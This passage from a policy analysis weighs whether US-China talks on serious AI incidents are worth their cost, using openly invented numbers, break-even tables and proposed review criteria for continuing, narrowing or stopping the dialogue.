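Talks can be worthwhile before they have changed much, if they require few resources and the danger is large. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how large the benefit has to be.

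Say that a serious AI incident occurs in 10 per cent of years. If a government misreads it, for example by taking an accident for an attack, the cost is 50. The talks cost 1 a year, which includes leaks, misplaced trust and diplomatic side effects as well as salaries and flights. Let *d* be the amount by which the talks raise the chance of a correct reading. Their expected benefit each year is

0.10 × 50 × *d* = 5*d*.

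The talks are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of reading an incident correctly by more than 20 percentage points (*d* > 0.20), say from 50 per cent to above 70. In general, the required rise is the yearly cost of the talks divided by the product of the yearly chance of an incident and the cost of misreading it.

| What changes | Cost of misreading | Yearly chance | Yearly cost of talks | Required rise |
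|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 10% | 1 | 20 points |
| A misreading could start a war | 200 | 10% | 1 | 5 points |
| A misreading leads only to a protest | 10 | 10% | 1 | 100 points |
| Incidents become common | 50 | 25% | 1 | 8 points |
| Incidents stay very rare | 50 | 2% | 1 | 100 points |
| Officials meet less and disclose less | 50 | 10% | 0.25 | 5 points |
| The talks leak valuable secrets | 50 | 10% | 4 | 80 points |

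Where the table shows 100 points, the talks would break even only if a misreading were certain without them and impossible with them. Two people who agree about everything that happened in Geneva and Washington can therefore still disagree about whether to continue, because one expects more incidents or fears leaks more. The two governments could also reach different answers, since they have different secrets to lose.

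A rise of 20 points is hard to achieve. In a hypothetical case, a credible warning raises the chance of a correct reading from 50 to 90 per cent, a gain of 40 points. But the sender's government must first learn of the incident in time (70 per cent), decide to send the warning (80 per cent) and get an answer (80 per cent). All three happen about 45 per cent of the time, so the average gain is only 18 points, slightly too small to justify the talks.

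If a domestic reporting law raises the first figure to 90 per cent, the average gain becomes 23 points and the talks are worth pursuing. But if the other side answers only one call in six, in line with the one earlier dialogue out of six that kept working in a crisis, the gain falls to about 5 points even with the law. Whether the talks are worth pursuing could therefore depend on whether reporting is required by law and how often the other side answers.

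The calculation leaves out benefits other than better readings. If shared testing methods also cut the yearly chance of an incident from 10 to 8 per cent, the expected loss from misreading would fall from 2.5 to 2.0 a year, even if readings did not improve. The required rise in correct readings would then be 12.5 points instead of 20. The calculation also leaves out the danger that a false assurance could make a correct reading less likely. If a government used the channel to disguise an attack, *d* would be negative.

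Officials can replace some of these numbers with evidence from small incidents, which are more common than serious ones. Each government could record how long it took to decide whether an intrusion was deliberate, whether a warning had arrived, and whether the decision was right. After a dozen cases, it could compare incidents of similar difficulty to get a rough idea of how much warnings help.

### When to continue, narrow or stop

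The two governments have had too little time for a fair judgement, but they shouldn't have unlimited time either. A reasonable review date is 25 September 2027, a year after the White House announced the channel. Either capital could use these conditions:

| Decision | Evidence at the review |
|---|---|
| Continue | Both sides have confirmed a definition and named their desks, they have answered most test calls, and at least one has given its developers a matching duty to report |
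| Narrow to the channel | The desks work, but meetings produce only general phrases, reveal too much or turn into arguments about chips |
| Narrow to expert exchange | The desks don't work, but an agency has adopted a testing method it learned from the other side |
| Stop | The talks have passed none of the tests after a six-month extension, or one side has knowingly sent a false assurance |

A government should also stop or change the talks before the review if the other side demands an unrelated concession, such as looser chip controls or silence about repression, as a condition of continuing to attend. It should do the same if there is evidence that its own officials have dropped a safety precaution because they trust the dialogue, though restoring the precaution is then more urgent than ending the meetings.

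Narrowing the talks to a duty desk will often make more sense than stopping them, because the desk can cost much less than a full dialogue. If the desk alone costs 0.1 a year in the starting case, it has to raise the chance of a correct reading by only 2 percentage points to be worth keeping. A single unanswered call is therefore a reason to find out what happened rather than to close the line. If Beijing suspends contact over an arms sale, or a new American president loses interest, the other government should keep its own desk staffed and continue sending test messages at the agreed times.
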